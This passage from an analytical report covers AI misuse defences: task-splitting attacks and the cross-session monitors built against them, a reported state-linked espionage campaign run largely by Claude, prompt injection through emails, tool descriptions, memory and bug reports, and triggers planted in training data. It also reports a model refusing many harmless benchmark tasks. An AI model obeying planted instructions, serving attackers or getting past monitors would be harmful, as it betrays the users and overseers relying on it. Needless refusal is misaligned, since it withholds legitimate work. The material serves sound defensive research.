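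With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the jailbreak methods did slightly better than splitting. Splitting had its largest advantage with GPT-5, which refused more and resisted jailbreaks better than the other models in the test. This fits the expectation that when a developer makes one pathway less effective, a different one becomes the best available to attackers who can choose.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

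Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation that the company stopped and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to AFP's *Anthropic says Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks* (2025), Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, and the group had tried to steal data from about 30 targets. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the attackers posed as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive testing, and that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently.

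The attackers also used software outside Claude to split the operation into small tasks that looked innocent and defensive, according to Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. Anthropic later identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

This case shows that real attackers split tasks, and that the evidence Anthropic needed was spread over several sessions. It doesn't show how far the attackers would have got by splitting tasks alone, because their false story about defensive testing was a kind of jailbreak. It is also only one case, and the details come from Anthropic.

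### Monitors that look across requests

Most monitors would have trouble detecting such a campaign because they check one session at a time. Brown and colleagues tested this by building an attack in which one model has the full goal and assigns narrow jobs, disguised as ordinary engineering, to stronger models in separate sessions. The coordinating model solved none of a set of difficult hacking exercises alone, but it solved 37 to 40% with the stronger models' help. At modest false-alarm rates, a standard monitor almost always caught attacks that split the task within one session, but only about 20% of those that spread it over several.

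Brown and colleagues then built a monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts and sends suspicious groups to a language model for review. They tested it on simulated traffic with a hundred benign conversations for every harmful one, and counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any part of it. The new monitor caught 66% of attacks, compared with 55% for a standard monitor with the same false alarm rate.

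The monitor wrongly refused something in 1.47% of benign conversations, which would be about 400 conversations in a stream of 27,200. It caught more than 80% of attacks when there were only ten benign conversations for every harmful one, but real services have far more benign conversations for each harmful one. Brown and colleagues say their monitor helps with distributed misuse but does not solve it.

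Any such monitor may be limited in what it can do. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, tested ten policies and found that when the service could not reliably link an attacker's requests, every policy either failed to stop split tasks or blocked too many ordinary users. They conclude that reading the requests better won't be enough, and that services need additional measures such as reliable identity checks or a cost for opening new accounts.

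Monitors for split tasks can also fail on other pathways. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors on about 6,200 simulated transcripts that included both split tasks and indirect prompt injections. They scored each monitor by AUC, the probability that it rates a random harmful transcript as more suspicious than a random benign one. A perfect monitor scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

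One monitor checked whether the requests across a whole conversation added up to something harmful. It scored 0.96 on split tasks but 0.52 on injections. A second monitor checked what the assistant was doing in the same conversation, and it scored 0.95 on split tasks and 0.99 on injections.

The 0.52 is less bad than it sounds, because the benign transcripts in the injection test also contained an attacker's instruction, which the assistant ignored. A monitor that reacts to hostile text would flag both kinds of transcript, and a company might well want to know about a failed attack. But its flags wouldn't show whether the assistant had obeyed. If the heater company chose this monitor for its 0.96, it would have good evidence about its staff but very little about whether the assistant had followed instructions in a stranger's email.

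Pramod and colleagues also checked when the monitors flagged a task. They wanted the first flag to come after the assistant's first harmful step and before the attacker's goal was complete. On split tasks, monitors that judged the assistant's actions did this in only 33 to 50% of cases. Almost all the mistimed flags came too early. Stopping a task early would still prevent the harm, but a monitor that flags preparatory steps will also interrupt people with no harmful intent. One model generated all the transcripts, so these figures might not apply to real traffic.

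### Arguing from the attacker's time

A developer may be able to show that causing a harm takes more time than attackers are willing to spend, even if it can't show that the harm is impossible. Clymer and colleagues build their safety case on this idea. The attackers in their example are novices with less than $30,000 who each spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

First, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the pathway. A red team tries to get them answered, and the developer records how much time each tester spends per answer. The developer tells testers when it would have banned their accounts, rather than actually banning them, and adds the time a second red team needed to get around a ban.

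The developer then estimates the expected damage per year:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. *f(t)* describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and *p(t)* is the chance of success for an attacker who spends time *t*. The added risk from the assistant is R with the assistant deployed minus R without it.

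Safeguards affect p(t), an attacker's chance of success after t days. Without safeguards, an attacker who makes Q useful requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests. If getting past the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, the attacker needs r/Q + E(r) days to reach the same chance of success. E(r) comes from the red team's results.

As an invented example, suppose a novice needs 100 answers, can use five a day, and has a 20% chance of success after using them all. Without safeguards, using the answers takes 20 days. If 60% of attackers would persist that long, 12% of attempts succeed. If safeguards add 40 days and only 5% of attackers would persist for 60 days, 1% of attempts succeed. The safeguards cut successes by more than 90%, even though attackers can still beat them.

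Now suppose one attacker in ten can get an account on a contractor platform that has no filters. Those attackers still succeed 12% of the time, so the overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 12%, or 2.1%. That is about twice the developer's estimate, even though the red team's measurements were correct.

The safety case includes claims that should expose such a mistake. One is that the tested safeguards represent the deployed ones. Another, which comes close to stating the single-route assumption, is that the assistant can raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices through one named pathway. Clymer and colleagues support this claim with experts' assessment of capability tests. Those tests help show what the model can help with, but they provide little information about who can access it or how.

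The red team's instructions are broader than those of many tests. Testers can break a request into parts, use other AI models and buy jailbreaks on black markets, so a good team might well find that splitting a task is the quickest method. But the team still tests the assistant from a user's position. Clymer and colleagues dismiss data poisoning because nobody able to poison the model would plausibly want to help novices develop pathogens. That may be right, but it is a guess about motives. The example also does not apply to a group like GTG-1002, whose members were not novices.

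The argument works best for slow harms. The hypothetical developer keeps testing after launch and commits to correcting a dangerous deployment within a month. In one simulation, risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a one-month response was fast enough. If an attacker needs only a few answers, or can finish in days, the developer may not have time to respond. Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem.

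They also acknowledge that the case is harder to make when there are many routes to a harm, because no list of requests will represent them all. They suggest testing a task that is unusually easy to get help with, so that anybody who fails at it would probably fail at the others. The developer would need evidence that the task is among the easiest to get help with. They describe the risk model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters.

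### When blocking the likeliest pathway helps

No developer can block every pathway, but it still makes sense to block the most obvious one. Doing so lowers risk if the alternatives cost more than most attackers can or will pay. In the price-list example, making typed requests ten times as expensive had limited benefit because attackers could switch to email for only $2,000 per success. If the next cheapest pathway had cost $50,000, the cost of causing the harm would also have risen tenfold.

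Blocking one pathway is also more effective if many attackers know of no other. This is plausible for novices working alone, at least until somebody publishes another method, but much less plausible for a state-sponsored group that can build its own software to divide up the work.

Anthropic attempts this kind of argument in its list of eight ways to get persistent help with a weapon, where it rates nearly all the alternatives to a public jailbreak as unlikely or difficult. The argument's strength depends on how well those difficulties have been measured. In the 2025 benchmark, splitting a question took at most twelve calls to the strong model, which is inexpensive. A biological weapon would require many correct answers and practical laboratory work, so splitting the whole project could be much harder than splitting one exam question, but the benchmark doesn't measure how much harder.

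A developer therefore needs at least a rough estimate of what the next cheapest pathway costs an attacker, and should consider it when choosing which pathway to work on next. Once stealing a price list costs $10,000 through typed requests and $2,000 through email, another month spent defending against typed requests won't raise the cost for an attacker who knows about both.

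## Attacks that arrive through third-party content and tools

Most safeguards against misuse are designed to detect a user who wants something harmful. Indirect prompt injection gets around them because the user is honest and the request is permitted. The attacker writes only the third-party content or tool output that the model reads while handling the request.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave an early description of the attack in *Not what you've signed up for*. They noted that an outsider could plant text where an application was likely to retrieve it, whereas people had until then assumed that the user prompts the model directly. They demonstrated the attack on Bing's chat, which ran on GPT-4, and on code-completion tools.

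### Following one email past the safeguards

In the theft of the heater company's price list, a competitor sends the support inbox a complaint that contains one sentence addressed to the assistant. Suppose the company has all the usual safeguards:

| Step | Safeguard that sees it | Why the step passes |
|---|---|---|
| The complaint arrives | Spam and malware filter | It has no attachment, link or code, and reads like other complaints |
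| A staff member asks for a summary of the morning's mail | Login and input filter | She is an employee, and summaries are what the assistant is for |
| The system adds the complaint to the model's input | Input filter, if the company also runs it on retrieved text | The filter screens for dangerous subjects, and prices aren't one |
| The model requests a search for the price list | Refusal training | Staff ask for prices every day |
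| The wrapper runs the search | File permissions | The assistant has the staff member's permissions, and she may read the list |
| The model requests an email to the competitor with the list attached | Output filter and tool permissions | The list is harmless text, and the assistant may send mail |
| The email appears in the log | Account monitoring | The log shows an employee with a good record making a normal request |

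None of these safeguards has malfunctioned. The staff member is an employee, she may read the price list, and the list is harmless text. But nothing in the system checks whether she wanted the assistant to send the list to anyone. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes more generally that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorised to take.

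The company could limit whom the assistant writes to, for example by allowing only known contacts. That would stop mail to an unfamiliar address, but it wouldn't stop this competitor if the company's contacts include everyone who has written to it.

Gavish (2026) notes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an injection may work without any direct input from the user. If the heater company had its assistant sort new mail automatically, the complaint could set off the theft overnight, without the staff member doing anything.

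### Why models confuse data with instructions

Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also works by mixing untrusted text with trusted text. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field, such as the one for a surname, and a poorly written program pastes it into its own command. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the surname to the database separately.

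Language models have no equivalent separation. A developer can mark where each piece of text came from and train the model to prioritize its owner's instructions. But the marks are part of the same stream as the text, and training only makes the model more likely to follow that priority. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have as good a remedy as SQL injection, according to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026). In the Centre's view, defenders can at best make attacks less likely or less damaging.

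A second difficulty is that users often want the assistant to act on what it reads. If a staff member types "book the repair this customer is asking for", the instruction that matters is in the customer's email, so the assistant can't ignore every instruction in an email. It has to work out which ones the staff member would endorse, and an attacker can word a planted instruction to look like a necessary part of her task.

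Even a very strong learned tendency can be a poor defence against someone who keeps trying. Willison argues that a 99% detection rate is a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. If a filter catches 99% of planted emails and its misses are independent, an attacker who sends 100 different emails has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Sending 300 raises the chance to 95%.

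### Tool descriptions, retrieved documents and memory

Outsiders can write the descriptions that come with a model's tools, as well as the emails it reads. Because the model receives these descriptions with every request, an instruction hidden in one can reach the model even if nobody uses the tool. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. For example, the firm behind the heater company's scheduling plug-in could state in the plug-in's description that every booking must include the customer's last three emails. If the model complied, the firm would receive those emails while staff saw the bookings appear as usual.

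Some agents also load skills, which are written instructions for particular kinds of task. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution risk*, drawing on a white paper from the vendor Noma Security, reports that defenders can log what a tool receives and returns but have no comparable record of what a skill did. This is because a skill goes straight into the model's working text, and its effect depends on the rest of the conversation.

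An attacker can plant one file in a document store that an assistant searches, then wait for a user to ask a question that retrieves it. The file may affect several users, long after the attacker has lost access to the store. A file with no instructions in it can also do harm. For example, a false repair guide could lead the assistant to give customers dangerous advice, and a filter that looks for commands addressed to the assistant would miss it.

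Memory can carry an attack from one session to the next. Suppose the assistant follows the planted instruction to save a note saying that a certain customer's invoices now go to a new address. The next day, it treats the note as its own record. Deleting the complaint would no longer help, and an investigator who looked only at the second session would find no sign of an outsider. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that research teams had broken AI agents in four ways within ten days, including by poisoning their memory.

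### A bug report that exposed secrets

Companies that build these models have had the same trouble with their own products. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes how Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee Security, attacked coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the vendors' own code repositories. An outsider submits a proposed code change with a tidy bug report in the description. An agent reads the report before any person does, extracts commands from it, gets them approved, runs them and posts the output on the discussion thread. With Anthropic's agent, Claude Code Action, this exposed secrets (credentials such as passwords and access keys).

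According to Meged, the injection only delivered the attack, and the vulnerabilities were in the software around the model. One part of the system approved a command because it looked safe, and another published the output by default. Either decision would have been reasonable alone, but together they let an outsider read the secrets.

Anthropic fixed each problem that Meged reported and paid him for his findings. He then found other bypasses, partly by studying what each fix had changed. By the last round, he could recover secrets without connecting to an outside server, writing a file or leaving a log entry. He says that paying for one bypass at a time encourages a company to consider the matter closed without changing the design that allows the next one, though he doesn't call the fixes careless.

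Google's agent had a different weakness. The software could fail to enforce a restriction the operator had configured when it ran a command. Google's advisory gave the flaw a severity score of 10.0, the highest possible. In OpenAI's Codex, one stage of a workflow could save material that a later stage accepted as trusted, much like the poisoned note in the heater assistant's memory.

Most of this account comes from Meged, who builds automated attack-testing tools for a living, but Anthropic's payments and Google's advisory are good evidence that the flaws were real. They were in default or recommended settings, so an ordinary customer could have had them without making any mistakes.

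### AgentDojo and attackers who adapt

Researchers often measure indirect injection with *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated workplaces. The original version has 97 ordinary tasks, which involve office work, banking, travel and team chat, and 629 security tests. In a typical test, a user asks an agent to summarise unread emails and forward the summary to a team leader, but one of the emails contains an instruction to send calendar entries to an outsider.

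*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a benchmark that places the injection where untrusted text would naturally appear, such as the body of an email. Afterwards, a program checks the state of the simulated workplace, for example whether the agent sent a particular email or moved money, so the scoring doesn't rely on another language model's judgment. The benchmark also gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request, to confirm that the agent can carry it out.

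Recent models can resist nearly all the attacks in these tests. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attacked tasks per model. With no added defence, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was also low, at 2.1%, but that model completed only 28% of the tasks when it was not under attack, so it may have been too weak to do what the attacker wanted.

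Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's score of zero does not show that it is immune. The benchmark's attacks are fixed, and in large-scale tests where attackers could adapt their methods, they succeeded against every frontier model included. Claude Fable 5 also refused many of the harmless tasks, possibly because it associated the simulated workplace with attacks. If so, its score may not reflect how it would perform with an ordinary inbox.

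A newer benchmark, AgentDyn, includes helpful instructions from third parties as well as hostile ones, according to *StepGuard* (2026). The helpful ones matter because a defence could get a good security score by making the agent ignore everything it reads. A heater company, for example, wants its assistant to follow the steps in a manufacturer's repair guide.

The best evidence about attackers who adapt comes from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They took 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and designed attacks for each one. Two of the 12 mainly concerned jailbreaks. In the most widely used of their automated methods, a language model repeatedly rewrote an attack, guided by scores of how well earlier versions had worked. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants.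 Some of the results for injection defences were:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text to show the model what to trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Run a separate detector on the text | Above 90% |
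| PIGuard | Runs a similar detector | 71% |
| MELON | Repeats the task with a harmless request and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks from AgentDojo had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign, so a company that relied on those figures would have thought it had nearly solved the problem. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

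These rates don't mean that nine out of ten planted emails would get past a detector. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. Their attacks on detectors also used the detector's confidence score, which a stranger emailing the heater company wouldn't see. But if the company uses a detector that anyone can buy or download, the stranger can practise on another copy and send only an email that got past it.

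Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. Training on more examples may not help much against sophisticated ones. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports that such training left agents easier to hijack in one case, and that a large collection of examples may contain the same attack many times.

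### What people have found in public

Laboratory tests provide little evidence of how often people attempt prompt injection in practice. In April 2026, Google published a search of Common Crawl, an archive that captures two to three billion web pages a month. Google searched for common injection phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and then had people review the results. Much of what it found was harmless, such as pranks and instructions to add context to a summary. Some injections were meant to make AI assistants promote the site's business, and others were meant to keep AI agents away. A small number were meant to steal data or delete files, and most of these were not very sophisticated.

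Google saw no large-scale use of the advanced methods that researchers had published the year before, but the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google reports only the relative increase, so the number of added pages could be small.

The security company Forcepoint found more serious attempts around the same time. One page contained complete instructions for a PayPal payment, intended for agents that can spend money, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint thought templates shared between sites suggested organised tools.

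In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 crawl and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about eight per million. Site operators had written 81% of the injections themselves, and only 2% came from visitors' comments. Many of the operators seem to have been defending their content from AI systems or trying to identify bots, so "attack" may be the wrong word for what they did.

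In a larger sample that included two other sources, about 70% of the injections were in places a browser never displays, such as page metadata. A staff member who opened the page to check it would usually see nothing wrong.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of these injections on 13 models, using four versions of each page. When models received the page as plain text, they followed the injection 3.9% of the time overall, and small models followed it 8% of the time. With formatting included, the rate was about 1% or lower, partly because some models failed on the longer input. In six cases, a model's response flagged the injection but still followed it. The models only had to summarise pages and had no tools, so the results don't show how often an agent would take a harmful action.

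Both web searches relied on known phrases, such as orders to ignore previous instructions, but many of the attacks that evaded detectors in Nasr and colleagues' study contained nothing so obvious. The searches also couldn't cover private inboxes. They are useful evidence about crude attacks on public pages, but they would have missed the competitor's complaint for both reasons.

In November 2026, the vendor Ox Security reported on 542,207 open-source software components, including skills and MCP servers, which offer tools to models through the Model Context Protocol. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path*, 22% of the MCP servers that Ox had flagged as suspicious contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% contained malicious code that runs on installation or import. For flagged skills, the figures were 26% and 0%.

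The 22% is a share of the MCP servers that Ox flagged, not of all MCP servers. If Ox had flagged 100 servers out of 10,000, 22 would contain such instructions, or 0.22% of the total. Ox sells security products and chose what to flag. The result is more useful for comparing scanning methods, because a company that scans new skills only for malicious code would have found nothing in the ones that Ox flagged.

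Ox also reports that 67% of MCP servers ran on computers controlled by the publisher, so customers couldn't check the code. The heater company can't check the code of its scheduling plug-in either. Even if it reads the tool's description carefully before connecting it, it has no control over next month's version.

### Removing one of the dangerous conditions

If a company can't reliably keep injections from influencing its model, it can limit what a hijacked model can do. Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta". An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, find private data and send it to the attacker.

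Removing any one of the conditions prevents this kind of theft, however clever the injection is. But the heater company's assistant exists to read customers' mail, search company files and send replies, so losing any of these abilities would make it much less useful.

It is also hard to be sure that a condition is absent. In the attack on Claude Code Action, the agent posted its output where the attacker could read it, and Meged later got secrets out without any outgoing connection. A company that had blocked its agent's internet access might have thought external communication was impossible. The trifecta also concerns theft, so it doesn't cover an injection that cancels a repair or a false guide that leads to bad advice.

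Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it changes the state of something or communicates externally

Cancelling a repair counts as changing state, even though no data leaves the company. If an agent needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. The heater company could let the assistant read mail, search files and write drafts, and have a staff member send the drafts.

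The rule is meant to prevent the most severe consequences, but it does so only if human approval stops harmful actions. Suppose the assistant writes 200 replies a day and staff must approve each one. Over 250 working days, they would review 50,000 replies, perhaps to catch a single theft of a price list. Willison worries that people who face constant requests for approval will start saying yes to everything. Requiring approval only for attachments or new recipients would reduce the burden, but the company would have to know in advance which actions need approval.

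An agent with only two of the properties can still do damage. For example, an agent that reads strangers' emails and manages the repair calendar, but can't access private files, could cancel appointments on an attacker's orders. The company would prevent this only if it counted the calendar as a sensitive system.

Memory creates another problem because the rule applies to one session at a time. On Monday, the assistant could read a hostile email and save a note without access to private files. On Tuesday, it could search those files and send mail while reading only its own notes. Each session appears to have two properties, but the note carries the attacker's instruction into Tuesday's session. The company has to treat the note as untrusted for as long as the note exists.

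### Planning before reading

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, tries to keep more of the assistant's usefulness by separating planning from untrusted data. It builds on Willison's (2023) *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants that can resist prompt injection*. In that pattern, one model plans the work and can use tools but never sees untrusted text, and a second, quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

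When a staff member asks for a summary of the morning's mail, CaMeL's planning model receives her request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches the mail, passes it to the quarantined model for a summary and displays the result. The competitor's sentence may spoil the summary, but the program contains no file search or outgoing email, and the quarantined model can't add one.

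Suppose she asks the assistant to send a customer the document he requested in his last email. The program has to include a file search and an outgoing message. The quarantined model extracts the document's name and the customer's address from the email, so an attacker who controls the email could substitute the price list or a different address. Willison's original design didn't prevent this.

CaMeL deals with it by tracking where each value came from. The software that runs the program records that the address came from an untrusted email, and it checks the company's policy before sending anything. A policy might allow mail to known addresses and require the user's approval for others. Another could prevent the assistant from sending wholesale prices to anyone outside the company.

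The first part of the guarantee is that untrusted text can't add a new action, though it can affect which of the planned branches the program follows. This doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, so rewording the injection doesn't help the attacker. The second part, which covers the data used in those actions, is only as good as the policies. If the heater company forgets to write a policy for price lists, CaMeL may send a price list when a request called for a different document.

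Somebody has to write and maintain those policies, and users still have to answer some approval requests. The planning model also needs each tool's output format in advance, because it can't see the output and adjust. Requests such as "deal with whatever came in today" work poorly because the right plan depends on what the mail contains.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 professional tasks that required several agents. Giving each agent CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. That is still a large loss for an office assistant, but if the trend continues, the loss will shrink as models improve.

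### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL was designed for one agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that its guarantee can fail when several agents work together. In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a coworker a summary of job applicants' details. The coordinator gets the details from a database agent and passes a summary to a notification agent. All three agents use CaMeL, but an attacker has planted an instruction in the database.

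The planning models of the first two agents never receive the planted text. The coordinator then includes the summary in its request to the notification agent, which treats the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent's planning model therefore accepts the attacker's instruction as trusted and adds a step that emails the applicants' details to an outside address.

If an agent can put the output of an untrusted tool into a request to another agent, the second agent's plan can depend on what an attacker wrote. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, this can happen in any system of the type they study that has more than one agent and at least one untrusted tool. Protecting each agent separately can't rule it out.

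Multi-CaMeL uses separate channels for instructions and data when one agent calls another, and stops tool output from entering the instruction channel. On the paper's version of AgentDojo, average attack success fell from 12.9% with no CaMeL to 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and to zero with multi-CaMeL. On the professional tasks, switching to multi-CaMeL reduced usefulness by another 3.2 percentage points. Because the benchmark uses fixed attacks, the system's design is better evidence of its security than the zero success rate.

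That argument depends on the user's request and the tool descriptions being trustworthy. If the owner of the scheduling plug-in writes an instruction into its description, the planning model will read it before writing the program. CaMeL also doesn't verify that retrieved documents are true, so a false repair guide would still produce a false answer. Even if the heater company adopted the full design, it would still need to decide whose tools to connect and whose documents to keep.

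## Poisoned training data, altered software and fine-tuning

Every defence against injection relies on the model and the software around it being what their owner believes they are. CaMeL's guarantee would offer little protection if an attacker had tampered with the planning model's training or with a library that the policy-checking software loads. An attacker who can do either has completed most of the attack before a staff member types the first request.

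The hardest form of data poisoning to detect is the backdoor, harmful behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase, is present. The doctored tickets in the heater company's table would plant a backdoor that makes a certain phrase trigger refunds. Deleting the tickets after training wouldn't remove the backdoor, because it is in the model's weights, whereas a false repair guide in the file store stops misleading the assistant once somebody deletes it.

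### A share of the data or a number of documents

Research on poisoning during pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training, usually assumed that attackers control a percentage of the data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, assumed 0.1% in 2024. If attackers needed a fixed share, large models would be harder to poison than small ones, because developers train them on more text and attackers would have to supply proportionally more poisoned text.

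*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. In this joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each made of the opening of an ordinary document, a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned from these would write normally until it saw the trigger and then produce gibberish.

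The table compares 250 documents with the number an attacker would need to poison 0.1% of the training data. The last column uses the poisoned documents' average length of 1,680 tokens.

| Parameters | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | About 24,000 |
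| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |

At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor, but 100 were not. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text, and the rises exceeded 200 by the end of training. They ran each set-up three times and also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of data, for 72 models in all.

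"Near-constant" is a fair description, though the effect of 250 documents varied with model size. In Anthropic's published charts, perplexity rose by about 240 for the smallest model and by 400 or more for the others. With 500 documents, the four model sizes ended much closer together. One possible explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the extra clean text.

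For the largest model, 250 documents is about 600 times fewer than the old assumption implied, but writing the documents was probably never the hard part. Anthropic points out that the main obstacle for attackers has been getting their material into a developer's dataset at all. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines that harder step. Earlier work focused on a few sources such as Wikipedia, which makes up only 0.067% of the documents in one modern training set. The new study traces text that outsiders place on other people's web pages through crawling and data selection to a trained model's answers. Some of this text can be lost at each stage. As an invented example, if a crawler collected 10% of an attacker's documents and half of those survived selection,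 the attacker would have to place 5,000 documents to get 250 into the training set.

### What gibberish shows about dangerous behaviour

The team chose gibberish because it can be measured in a freshly pretrained model, whereas many dangerous behaviours, such as writing vulnerable code when triggered, can only be measured reliably after further training. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models, or for behaviours such as bypassing safety guardrails, which earlier researchers found harder to plant.

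Souly and colleagues also didn't put the poisoned models through post-training, the later stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant that refuses harmful requests. They describe earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive this stage as inconclusive. Zhang and colleagues found that gibberish backdoors did survive, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors persisted more in large models, but they didn't plant theirs during pretraining. The 250-document result therefore doesn't demonstrate a complete attack on a finished assistant, as Souly and colleagues acknowledge.

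Two of their smaller experiments come closer. In the first, they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, which is a controlled change in behaviour rather than a breakdown into gibberish. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, which the team varied from 0.1% to 5%. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

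In the second experiment, the team trained a dangerous behaviour into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, by fine-tuning it to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. A given number of poisoned examples had much the same effect whether they were mixed with 1,000 clean ones or 100,000. The rule therefore extends to a backdoor that defeats refusals, but during fine-tuning the attacker has to get poisoned examples into a smaller dataset that the developer assembles deliberately. Souly and colleagues note that outside contractors often supply such data and that attackers might infiltrate those contractors, though researchers have studied this less than poisoning of the public web.

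Follow-up work has moved towards the missing cases. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and Loughridge, 2026) studies backdoors in agents. It includes an attack aimed at remote code execution, where an outsider runs commands on someone else's machine, which is much closer to what a company would fear from its assistant.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) used models of four sizes and two triggered behaviours, gibberish and a switch to French. It sets the poison as a share of tokens, and its scaling plots measure performance on ordinary text, so it doesn't directly repeat the 250-document test. But it treats the relationship between poison and damage as varying by regime, which is a good reason not to apply the number 250 to a model trained under other conditions.

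### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

Suppose a trigger occurs in one of every ten million prompts, and a developer tests its model on 100,000 random prompts. The chance that at least one of them contains the trigger is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 1%

The developer would need about 30 million prompts to have a 95% chance of encountering the trigger. A service that handles 50 million prompts a day would encounter it by accident about five times daily. An attacker who knows the phrase can type it at any time.

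Even this calculation is too optimistic about the test, because it assumes that somebody would recognise the bad answer. Gibberish is easy to spot, but one wrongly approved refund among 30 million replies would look like an ordinary mistake. If the trigger is a string that nobody types by accident, testers will not find it with random prompts, however many they try.

Red teaming as described so far doesn't help much either. Red-teamers vary their requests and wording, but a backdoor depends on one phrase that has nothing to do with the request. Souly and colleagues found that, without that phrase, their backdoored fine-tuned models still refused harmful requests and performed about as well on standard benchmarks as models fine-tuned on clean data. The models also refused after a phrase that merely resembled the trigger, so a tester who was off by a letter or two might see nothing unusual.

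### Checking the data and searching for triggers

Anthropic thinks poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because attackers have to choose their documents before the developer inspects the data and the model. The developer can start with a provenance check, recording where each document came from and who could have changed it, so that it can leave out sources it doesn't trust.

Such a check needn't be perfect to be useful. In the pretraining experiment, a filter that removed 60% of the 250 poisoned documents would have left 100, too few for the attack to work. An attacker who knew about the filter would have to place 625 documents to get 250 through, or 25,000 if the filter caught 99%. False alarms also do much less harm here than in a filter on user requests, because a developer loses little by wrongly discarding 0.1% of its clean text and no user is waiting for an answer.

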